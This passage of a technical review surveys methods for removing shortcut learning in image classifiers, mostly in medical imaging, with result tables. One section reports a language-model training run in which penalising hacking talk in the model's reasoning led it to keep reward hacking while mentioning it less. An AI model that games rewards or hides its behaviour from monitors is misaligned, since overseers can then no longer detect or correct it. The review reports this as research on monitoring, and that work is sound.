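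"Right for the Right Reasons" tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits but only 55% on Decoy MNIST. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

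$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because a model that relies on the shortcut will also score well on a validation set that contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but a far larger value reduced accuracy to chance.

The penalty discourages one cue without specifying what should replace it. Another experiment used tiny coloured images that a model could classify by checking either whether the four corners match or whether three pixels in the top row all differ. Networks always learned the corner rule until the corners were marked as irrelevant, when they switched to the other rule. At intermediate penalty settings, they used a mixture of both. Fifty marked images were enough for the switch, provided that every training batch included some of them. Both rules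 were equally valid in this dataset, but in a photograph of a bird, the next easiest rule could rely on another piece of scenery outside the marked region.

Ross and colleagues also used this behaviour to search for shortcuts that nobody has marked. They train a model, mark the pixels with the largest gradients, train a second model with a penalty on those pixels, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy reached on ordinary digits. Some later models used the squares again, so a person still has to decide which model relies on the best features.

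Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient in the penalty with contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's activations into a part from a chosen group of pixels and a part from the rest. This gives a whole coloured patch in an ISIC skin-lesion image a single score, whereas a gradient treats each pixel separately. But ISIC contains no malignant lesions with a patch, so testing on its original images cannot show how a model trained with this penalty would classify one.

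### Concept-guided fine-tuning

Drawing masks by hand is slow, and large models are expensive to train from scratch. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) avoid both problems by adjusting a trained model with automatically generated masks. Most of their models are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

The concepts come from the procedure that Oikarinen and colleagues used for label-free bottlenecks, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-3. For a bird, the language model might generate "long beak" and "wings". Elisha and colleagues then use Grounded-SAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, to search for each concept in 30 images of the class. They drop concepts that it detects too rarely, which leaves 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The mask $S$ for a training image is the union of the regions outlined for all its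 concepts.

For the attribution, they start with the score of a class and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it among the image patches at each layer so that the total stays the same. This gives each position $p$ a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $\bar S$ is everything outside the mask. The first term rewards relevance on the concepts and the second penalizes it elsewhere. A further term keeps the model close to its own predictions, since fitting the maps alone would badly damage accuracy. The fine-tuning itself uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

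The table gives the accuracy of one of the models, ViT-B, on five test sets that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The first four rows cover only classes that Elisha and colleagues left out of fine-tuning. SI-Score has three parts.

| Test set | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that standard models get wrong | 17.2% | 25.4% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual poses, backgrounds and viewpoints | 34.3% | 41.0% |
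| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and sculptures | 34.7% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 34.0% | 35.7% |
| SI-Score | Objects in varied locations | 34.3% | 39.2% |
| SI-Score | Objects at varied rotations | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| SI-Score | Objects at varied sizes | 55.3% | 63.2% |

The gains on unseen classes suggest that fine-tuning changed how the model treats images in general, not just how it recognises the 500 classes it was tuned on. The gains were also larger on photographs than on sketches and artwork, which often have plain backgrounds. We would expect this if fine-tuning reduced reliance on the background. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed. Fine-tuning the same model with Ross and colleagues' penalty gave 44.8% on rotated objects, about seven points less.

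The concepts contributed only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1% after training with plain outlines of the whole object as masks, and to 26.1% with concept masks. On ObjectNet, the results for the two kinds of mask were within a point of each other. Across Elisha and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned ViT-B scored between 24.1% and 27.8% on ImageNet-A, so a two-point difference is weak evidence that concepts are better than outlines. Concept masks did better on ordinary ImageNet images, where training with outlines lowered accuracy by about one point.

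Most of the effect on ImageNet-A came from the penalty on relevance outside the mask. Without that term, accuracy after fine-tuning was 19.1% instead of 24.1%. Removing the reward for relevance inside the mask made no difference on ImageNet-A but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by two points. This supports Ross and colleagues' decision to penalise only what is irrelevant.

None of the five test sets isolates a known shortcut, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the model ignoring shortcuts. Relevance maps overlapped better with object outlines after fine-tuning, but the loss rewards almost exactly this overlap.

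The choice of concepts could also preserve a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context into the masks, reasoning that a branch can help identify a lorikeet and water a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that includes the water would reward the model for using the background.

### When the absence of a patch becomes the cue

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Missing?* that the usual penalty can fail wherever the mask is placed, because a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence, and an attribution map cannot highlight a feature that is not in the image.

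They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. In a toy example, they trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on red and blue pixels and a negative weight on green ones. For an image without green, a standard attribution map highlighted the red and blue pixels, although they carry no information about the class.

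To test the consequences for shortcuts, they used a balanced set of 1,168 ISIC training images and added a coloured patch to every benign lesion and to no malignant one. They then trained a convolutional network on these images with and without a penalty on the patch. As the attribution $\mathcal{A}(x,t)$ of image $x$ for class $t$ they used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. With $P(x)$ as the mask of the patch, the ordinary penalty is

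$$2\lambda\,\frac{|\mathcal{A}(x,t)\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|}$$

where $t$ is the correct class. Since only benign training images have a patch, the penalty only ever limits the patch's effect on the "benign" score. Its effect on the "malignant" score remains free.

Suppose a patch adds $u$ to the benign score and $v$ to the malignant score. The network picks the class with the higher score, so only $u - v$ matters. Without a penalty, training might arrive at $u = 3$ and $v = -3$, a difference of 6. The ordinary penalty pushes $u$ towards zero, but the network can keep the same difference with $v = -6$. The patch then no longer raises the benign score, but it still makes a lesion look less malignant.

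Hesse and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the attribution for the other class $t'$ as well:

$$\lambda\,\frac{|\mathcal{A}(x,t)\,P(x)| + |\mathcal{A}(x,t')\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|}$$

This roughly doubled the computation needed for training, which rises further with more classes. The table shows accuracy in each of the four groups, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a network trained and tested only on images without patches.

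| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Ordinary penalty | 96% | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| Penalty for both classes | 91% | 74% | 43% | 88% |
| No patches in training | – | 84% | – | 77% |

On images without patches, the ordinary penalty raised average accuracy from 51% to 77%, close to the 81% of the network trained without patches. But the network trained with the penalty still correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, so in a clinic it would miss the other 83% of these cancers. A developer who tested only on images without patches would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

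The penalty for both classes raised average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that it successfully removes the bias. However, their results on images with patches show that patches still pushed predictions towards "benign", though much less than before. Adding a patch reduced accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% and raised accuracy on benign lesions from 74% to 91%. If the patches had only covered or distracted from the lesion, accuracy on benign lesions should have dropped too.

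Attribution maps showed little sign of this. On images like the training set, the ordinary penalty reduced the share of attribution inside the patch from 40% to 8%, and the penalty for both classes reduced it to 7%. On images where the malignant lesions carried the patch, the share with the penalty for both classes was 8%, but the network still misclassified more than half of those lesions. Once training has minimised an attribution, a low value is poor evidence that the network ignores the region.

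For both penalties, Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength $\lambda$ that gave the best results on unbiased data, which a developer may not have.

In a further test, only half of the training samples contained the bias. All three networks then had almost the same accuracy on images without patches (82% to 83%), so this measure could not distinguish them. When the patches were on the malignant lesions instead of the benign ones, average accuracy was 41% without a penalty, 46% with the ordinary penalty and 64% with the penalty for both classes. Another test used a vision transformer trained on the fully biased images. When the patches were again moved to the malignant lesions, its accuracy rose from 16% without a penalty to 56% with the ordinary penalty and 60% with the penalty for both classes, so reliance on the absence of patches seems to have mattered less for this model.

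Ross and colleagues' original loss may be harder to evade in this way because it sums over the classes. In a two-class network like theirs, the penalty then depends on $u - v$, not on $u$ alone. They reported only that summing made results slightly more stable. Hesse and colleagues point out the similarity but did not test that version. Elisha and colleagues' relevance maps start from the score of a single class, so their method could have the same weakness, although penalising everything outside the object is different from penalising one patch.

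Networks can also rely on the absence of features other than artificial patches. In networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel of the last layer before the classifier, and pasted into each one a small piece of another image that the channel responded to least. In VGG19, one of these networks, this cut the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, whereas a random piece cut it only to 2.68. The effect was significant in all 512 channels. Many of these channels seemed to help separate similar classes. For example, one responded to border collies and was suppressed by pieces of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

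The effect on predictions is harder to measure, because a piece of a Leonberger also adds evidence for "Leonberger". In a ResNet-50, pasting in eight suppressing pieces changed 84% of correct predictions, compared with 8% for random pieces. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the pieces only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Absence alone therefore affects some predictions, but far fewer than the first comparison suggests.

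### When a penalty cannot identify the shortcut

All these methods need someone or something to mark the shortcut. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examine what happens without such marks. They penalise a linear model's weights instead of its attributions. The two are closely related because the gradient of a linear model's output with respect to a feature is that feature's weight.

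Their model has three kinds of input. Known concepts $C$ are features that an expert has confirmed as relevant, and most of the methods leave their weights largely unpenalised. The penalty applies to all other features, which include unknown concepts $U$ that are relevant and shortcuts $S$. The hope is that the model will drop the shortcuts and keep the concepts it needs.

Whether the penalty stops the model from using a shortcut depends on what the shortcut correlates with. Suppose the label is $C + U_1 + U_2$, and the penalty applies to the weights on $U_1$, $U_2$ and the shortcut $S$, but not to the weight on $C$. If $S$ is a copy of $C$, the model can use $C$ without a penalty, so the weight on $S$ goes to zero. Now suppose $S$ equals $U_1 + U_2$ plus a little noise. With enough data, a model without a penalty would give weights of 1 to $U_1$ and $U_2$ and zero to $S$. An L1 penalty,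 which adds up the sizes of the weights, is 2 for this solution but only 1 for using $S$ alone, so it moves all the weight to the shortcut. An L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, leads to weights of about 1/3 on $U_1$, 1/3 on $U_2$ and 2/3 on $S$.

Hong and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern. All the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts. When it also correlated with unknown ones, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut and L2 spread the weight between the shortcut and the unknown concepts. Both made the model depend more on the shortcut than it did without a penalty. This conflicts with the paper's general result that an L2 penalty cannot increase the weight on a shortcut. The example above is an exception to that result.

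The standard penalties also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. The only method that succeeded in all three simulations penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the label. But Hong and colleagues supplied those estimates themselves, setting them to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature. This is much like marking the shortcut in a mask.

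Results on real data were mixed. A suitable penalty removed most of the reliance on colour in a version of Colored MNIST. However, the known concepts came from a network trained on unbiased images, and a developer who had such images could simply train on them. On pairs of sentences where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation also lowered accuracy. When the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, ten artificial shortcuts derived from the length of stay were difficult to remove.

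Penalties on weights also worked less well in deeper models. When Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts. Later layers can amplify the effect of a small weight in the first layer. Ross and colleagues' penalty is better in this respect because it uses the gradient of the final output.

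### A penalty on written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text seems to be a more convenient explanation than a map of pixels, because a developer could search it for signs of a shortcut and penalize those. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

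Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

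This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The rise in hacking is harder to interpret, because models can discover more hacks as training goes on whether or not anyone penalizes their reasoning.

An image attribution is tied more directly to the model's behaviour than written reasoning is, because a fixed formula computes it from the network's weights and the image. Training can reduce the gradient on a patch only by changing how the class scores respond to that patch, at least for small changes near the training images. Hesse and colleagues' network kept much of its reliance on the shortcut only because the ordinary penalty covered one of the two class scores, and covering the other reduced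 the reliance further. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, and the model can stop mentioning a hack while still carrying it out, so penalising the text alone does not directly limit the behaviour.

Penalising the text also makes the model harder to monitor, because open mentions of hacking are one of the easiest ways to catch it. Google cites this incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Its researchers could detect the unmentioned hacks because they also examined the solutions. Hesse and colleagues similarly exposed the remaining shortcut by adding patches to malignant lesions.

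## Evidence from medical images

Researchers have found shortcuts in several kinds of medical image classifier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which pneumonia detectors learned to recognise the hospital system, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described classifiers for collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such classifiers are least reliable for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman et al., 2023) reports that the COVID-19 detectors DeGrave and colleagues examined in 2021 relied on markers, arrows and image edges. These features can reveal which collection an X-ray came from.

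Researchers have tested the remedies on data ranging from images with drawn-on artefacts to real images chosen so that a patient's age or hospital predicts the diagnosis. None of the first three remedies described below was tested on images from a hospital whose data had not been used to train or correct the model.

### Correcting a model along an artefact's direction

Pahde and colleagues build on Reveal to Revise, a procedure that some of them proposed in 2023. In this procedure, a developer looks for a suspicious artefact, represents it as a direction in the network's activations, corrects the network and tests it again. Two of the correction methods belong to the ClArC (class artifact compensation) family, which Anders and colleagues introduced and Dreyer and colleagues extended.

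For corrections, Pahde and colleagues recommend using the direction $h$, the difference between the average activations for images with and without the artefact. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compute a direction the same way in their work on word vectors. Finding $h$ requires a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the artefact, but no outline of the artefact.

A developer can start with a few labeled images, rank the rest by how strongly they activate a direction for the artefact, check the top ones by eye and repeat. The weights of a linear classifier work better than $h$ for this ranking. They separated ISIC images with and without rulers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every layer tested. The choice of layer mattered more for pacemakers in chest X-rays, where the AUROC rose from 0.70 in an early layer of one network to 0.98 in a later layer.

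Projective ClArC corrects the network without further training. Like the projections used for concept erasure, it shifts each image's activations along $h$, for example to where the average clean image lies. Right Reason ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on

$$\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2$$

where $f(a)$ is the class score for activations $a$. This is Ross and colleagues' penalty with the marked pixels replaced by a direction, so it also works for artefacts that have no location, such as a brighter image.

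To test these corrections, Pahde and colleagues inserted an artefact into some training images of one class per dataset. They drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, on 20% of melanoma images. They added a timestamp to 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease, and brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They then added each dataset's artefact to its test images of every class. The table gives accuracy on those images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

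| Correction | Skin, ResNet-50 | Endoscopy, ResNet-50 | Chest, ResNet-50 | Skin, ViT | Endoscopy, ViT | Chest, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 42% | 25% |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 51% | 82% | – | 59% | 54% | – |
| Right Reason ClArC | 76% | 96% | 79% | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| Projective ClArC | 59% | 92% | 76% | 30% | 43% | 32% |
| None, tested without the artefact | 87% | 97% | 81% | 81% | 93% | 80% |

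On the ResNet-50, Right Reason ClArC removed most of the harm and barely changed accuracy on clean images. On the transformer, neither version of ClArC helped much. The penalty on marked pixels helped more, but accuracy remained far below its level on clean images.

Pahde and colleagues also measured how much the class score changes when the activations move along the artefact's direction. This is the usual measure of success, but it would not have revealed the failure on the transformer. With Right Reason ClArC, the transformer's sensitivity fell to 0.00 on all three datasets, but the artefact still misled the model almost as often as before. The penalty directly minimises this sensitivity, and the transformer probably represented the artefact along other directions too. A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, since the strength that did best on the validation data was between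 10 and 50 for the transformer, compared with a billion or more for the convolutional image networks.

The measure can also fail to show that a correction worked. In recordings of the heart's electrical activity, Pahde and colleagues added a burst of noise to half of the training examples of one heart condition. Adding the noise to other test recordings then made the network wrongly report that condition 43% of the time. Right Reason ClArC reduced this rate to 9% and Projective ClArC to 2%, although a related sensitivity score rose slightly in both cases.

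Projective ClArC can also reduce a model's accuracy on clean images. On the skin images, it cut the clean accuracy of VGG16, an older network, from 85% to 42%. Applying the shift only to images that appear to contain the artefact kept clean accuracy at 84% and gave the same benefit on images with the circle.

Tracing the direction back to the image produces a rough outline of the artefact, which can replace the hand-drawn mask that the older pixel penalty otherwise needs. With these automatic masks, the penalty raised VGG16's accuracy on skin images with the circle from 25% to 70%, compared with 73% for exact masks.

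All of these corrections targeted artefacts that Pahde and colleagues had inserted. For real artefacts, such as rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, they only found the affected images and located the artefacts in them. They did not test whether correcting the model for a real artefact improves diagnosis.

### Switching off prototypes

Nauta and colleagues tested a real artefact, the coloured patches in ISIC's benign images. They trained the prototype model PIP-Net on skin lesions and used existing outlines of the patches to identify the prototypes that responded to them. There were 43, out of the 119 that affected the prediction. They set the weights of these 43 to zero without retraining the model. The table shows accuracy before and after this change, and its last row uses malignant images with patches pasted on.

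| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 9.1% | 65.7% |

After the edit, a pasted patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by only about four percentage points. In Hesse and colleagues' network, it still lowered accuracy by 45 points, even with the penalty for both classes. The two experiments used different networks and training images, but PIP-Net's design may explain part of the gap. A prototype can only add evidence for a class, so a patch prototype cannot directly count against "malignant". With the patch prototypes off, a patch has few other ways to affect the result.

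The edited model still classified benign images more accurately when they contained a patch. It may still rely partly on the shortcut, or the lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify. The edited model also missed about three in ten malignant lesions without patches, so the edit did not make it a good detector of skin cancer.

The second case used hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, where the shortcut came from ordinary clinical practice. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 responded only to one view, which staff take in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Patients who cannot move often have a broken hip. When Nauta and colleagues switched off the prototypes tied to this view, the model abstained on roughly half of the images taken from it, giving both classes a score of zero.

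Abstaining is safer than guessing from the view, but it leaves many of the patients most likely to have a fracture without a prediction. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer after such an edit, but they did not try this or test the model on X-rays from another hospital.

PIP-Net sometimes learns too little to be worth editing. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net, trained on chest X-rays with 14 labels, produced meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" (an AUROC of 0.84) and "support devices" (0.61).

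### Concepts from medical texts

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo, a concept bottleneck meant to prevent a model from learning a shortcut, whereas the previous two methods repair a model that has already learned one. KnoBo's concepts come from medical documents. A search program finds passages about each disease in PubMed, a database of medical articles, and GPT-4 turns them into questions that can be answered from an image, such as "Is there lung collapse?" Each new question is then used as a search query, and the process repeats until there are 150 questions.

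The concept scores come from separate data. For X-rays, a language model read the clinical reports in a large collection from Boston and marked whether each report implied each concept. Yang and colleagues trained one small classifier per concept on those marks and then left the classifiers fixed. Only the final linear layer learns from the biased dataset, and a second loss term restrains it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N\,N_C}\,\big\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \big\rVert_1$$

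Here $W$ holds the layer's weights for $N$ classes and $N_C$ concepts. A language model sets each entry of $W_{\text{prior}}$ to +1 if the concept should count for the disease and −1 if it should count against it. The term discourages the layer from using "lung collapse" as evidence of health just because the training data pair the two.

To test KnoBo, Yang and colleagues selected real images so that one attribute perfectly predicted the label in training. For example, all the training images of one disease might show men, and all the images of another disease might show women. They reversed the link in the test images. A model that used only the attribute would get every test image wrong, and a model that used neither the attribute nor the disease would score 50%.

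The table compares KnoBo with an ordinary fine-tuned transformer and with a control network that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same concept marks. The control has no bottleneck, so its final layer can use any feature.

| Attribute with the reversed link | Fine-tuned transformer | Concept training, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 30.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| X-ray: age | 3.2% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
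| X-ray: standing or lying down | 2.7% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: source dataset | 0.1% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: part of the body | 38.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 59.2% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 10.0% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

KnoBo did better than the ordinary network on all ten tests, often by a wide margin. But on X-rays its accuracy was still below 50% for age and patient position, so those attributes misled it more often than not.

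Much of the improvement came from the concept marks rather than the bottleneck. On the four X-ray tests unrelated to the image's source, the control averaged 60.9% and KnoBo 60.4%. The bottleneck helped most when the shortcut was the hospital or dataset. This makes sense because features such as a scanner's typical contrast or an image's border don't correspond to any medical concept, so a layer that receives only concept scores has less access to them than the control network, which could use them directly.

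Two other bottlenecks in the comparison show that readable concepts alone are not enough for robustness. KnoBo averaged 58.8% on the reversed X-ray tests. A hybrid model that used the same concepts but added a path bypassing them averaged 30.6%, about the same as a linear classifier on the unrestricted features (30.7%). A bottleneck with concepts chosen for each biased dataset and scored by a medical version of CLIP reached 34.8%.

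Using the medical literature added little to accuracy. Averaged over the original and reversed links, accuracy on X-rays was 74.3% with PubMed concepts and 72.9% with concepts that GPT-4 wrote without any documents. On skin lesions, the figures were 78.3% and 78.4%. Doctors can, however, use the documents to look up where a concept came from. Two medical students rated the PubMed concepts for X-rays as highly relevant to diagnosis (3.7 out of 4) but harder to verify in an image (2.8).

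On ordinary datasets without a deliberate bias, KnoBo scored higher than the fine-tuned transformer on X-rays (73.1% versus 70.2%) but lower on skin images (78.1% versus 84.3%). No large collection of skin images with doctors' reports was available, so Yang and colleagues used captions generated by the GPT-4V model instead.

These tests are more realistic than tests that use a pasted circle because nobody altered the images. They are still artificial, because few real datasets have a perfect link and the reversed hospital tests use the same two sources as the training set with their roles swapped.

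### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Most of the experiments above began with a known artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal an artefact that the developer doesn't know about. In one task, networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development. The researchers added a hospital's tag to the images of the youngest stage in one version of the data, and stripes or a blurred background in others. They called a network faulty if adding the signal changed its prediction to the linked class in more than 85% of cases, and normal if this happened in fewer than 10%.

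Attribution maps of the faulty network highlighted the tag when an image contained it. Maps of the normal network often highlighted it too, although that network did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method, and the normal network's scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw only one of these maps would have trouble telling whether the network was faulty.

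On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the two networks. This difference would not help a developer who has no normal network for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how much a network relies on concepts the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when they named those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. When they named only clinical concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

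In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with the concept method.

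*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

Looking at many images together may work better than looking at one map at a time. For each image in a class, Pahde and colleagues compute how much each internal channel contributed to the prediction. They then plot the images so that those with similar contributions lie close together, and a person inspects any group that stands apart. One such group contained images of melanomas with rulers, and another contained images of ordinary moles with band-aids. Because the method examines images that contain the artefact, it avoids the hardest situation in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

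However, common shortcuts may not appear as outliers. The noise in half of the heart recordings formed a group that looked like normal behaviour, and Pahde and colleagues exposed it only with a different technique that describes the typical ways a model reaches a class. They also knew which artefacts to look for, since rulers and band-aids in ISIC were already well known. The experiments therefore do not show that someone without this knowledge would have recognised the groups as a problem.

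The emergency-room view in the hip X-rays is better evidence that inspecting prototypes can reveal shortcuts, because Nauta and colleagues noticed it while looking through PIP-Net's prototypes. They also found a prototype for casts and splints in a set of ankle X-rays. The images with casts and splints came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the data. Removing them from the training set is a simpler repair than editing the model. Neither finding came from a controlled study, so nobody knows how many shortcuts the inspection missed.

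### Fairness at other hospitals

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data. Sensitivity (the share of ill patients they detect) stayed above 85% in most of these tests.

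Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied debiased models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and six training methods. The methods included standard training, training that gives more weight to neglected groups, and adversarial training that removes an attribute from the network's features. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses.

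Standard networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The network missed enlarged hearts about 20 points more often in one age group than in another, and several debiasing methods closed this gap with little loss in overall accuracy. The fairer models did worse on some other measures. On the "no finding" task, for example, the reliability of their predicted probabilities varied more between groups.

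Yang, Zhang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-ray datasets from other places, including hospitals in California, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but weak in another three.

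Models whose features contained less information about patients' attributes were often the fairest at other sites. This somewhat supports removing a cue from a network's features, as the erasure methods do, over adjusting the network until the groups' error rates match. But the finding is a correlation across trained models, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not test concept bottlenecks, prototype deletion or ClArC. A fairness gap is also an indirect measure of shortcuts, since a disease can be harder to see in one group for other reasons.

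### When a cue is both a shortcut and a symptom

Medical cues are often harder to judge than the background behind a bird, which has no bearing on the species and can be deleted without much thought. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. Ink marks on the skin can have a medical meaning because a dermatologist made them, but they do not make a lesion malignant. A chest drain is strong evidence of a collapsed lung, but it does not help find untreated cases.

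The emergency-room view of the hip shows why experts could reasonably disagree. Suppose that the appearance of the bone is independent of the view once we know whether there is a fracture. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds}(\text{fracture} \mid \text{bone}, \text{view}) = \frac{P(\text{bone} \mid \text{fracture})}{P(\text{bone} \mid \text{no fracture})} \times \text{odds}(\text{fracture} \mid \text{view})$$

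In a hypothetical hospital, 80% of patients with the emergency view have a fracture, compared with 20% of the others. If a slightly suspicious appearance of the bone doubles the odds of a fracture, the probability is 89% with the emergency view and 33% without it. Both figures are correct within that hospital, and a model that ignored the view would be less accurate there.

Suppose the model is moved to a hospital that takes this view of every patient, and only 30% of them have a fracture. The same bone should now give a fracture probability of 46%, but the model would still output 89%. A doctor deciding whom to treat first might keep the view as evidence, while a radiologist who already knows that the patient can't walk would remove it to get an independent reading of the bone.

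Age can also create a spurious correlation, through changes visible in the anatomy. One of PIP-Net's strongest prototypes for hip fractures focused on the hip joint, although the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the prototype responds to arthritis and bone loss. Bone loss increases with age and makes fractures more likely, so it is a plausible sign of a fracture, but patients can have it without one. A model that relies on it could miss a broken hip in a young patient and falsely report one in an old patient.

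A model restricted to medical concepts can still rely on spurious correlations. Many findings on a chest X-ray become more common with age, so a model can roughly estimate a patient's age from accurate scores for them. This may be why KnoBo did so badly when the link between age and diagnosis reversed. Deleting every concept that correlates with age would remove much of what a radiologist looks for.

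Sometimes a network cannot separate a spurious cue from a symptom, even when experts can. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may represent natural variation in skin tone together with the colour patterns that indicate a dangerous lesion, so removing the skin-tone feature would also damage the representation of those patterns.

The studies provide little evidence of how often doctors would agree on what to remove. Nauta and colleagues consulted one trauma surgeon about the bone prototypes. A second surgeon might have kept the emergency-room view, or removed the signs of bone loss as well.

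## Comparison with methods that need no interpretation

A developer who knows the shortcut can counter it without looking inside the model. For example, if every training image is labeled with both the bird and the background, training can give more weight to images of waterbirds on land. Such methods are the main alternatives to concept deletion and feature ablation, and most are simpler.

### Changing how much each example counts

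Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

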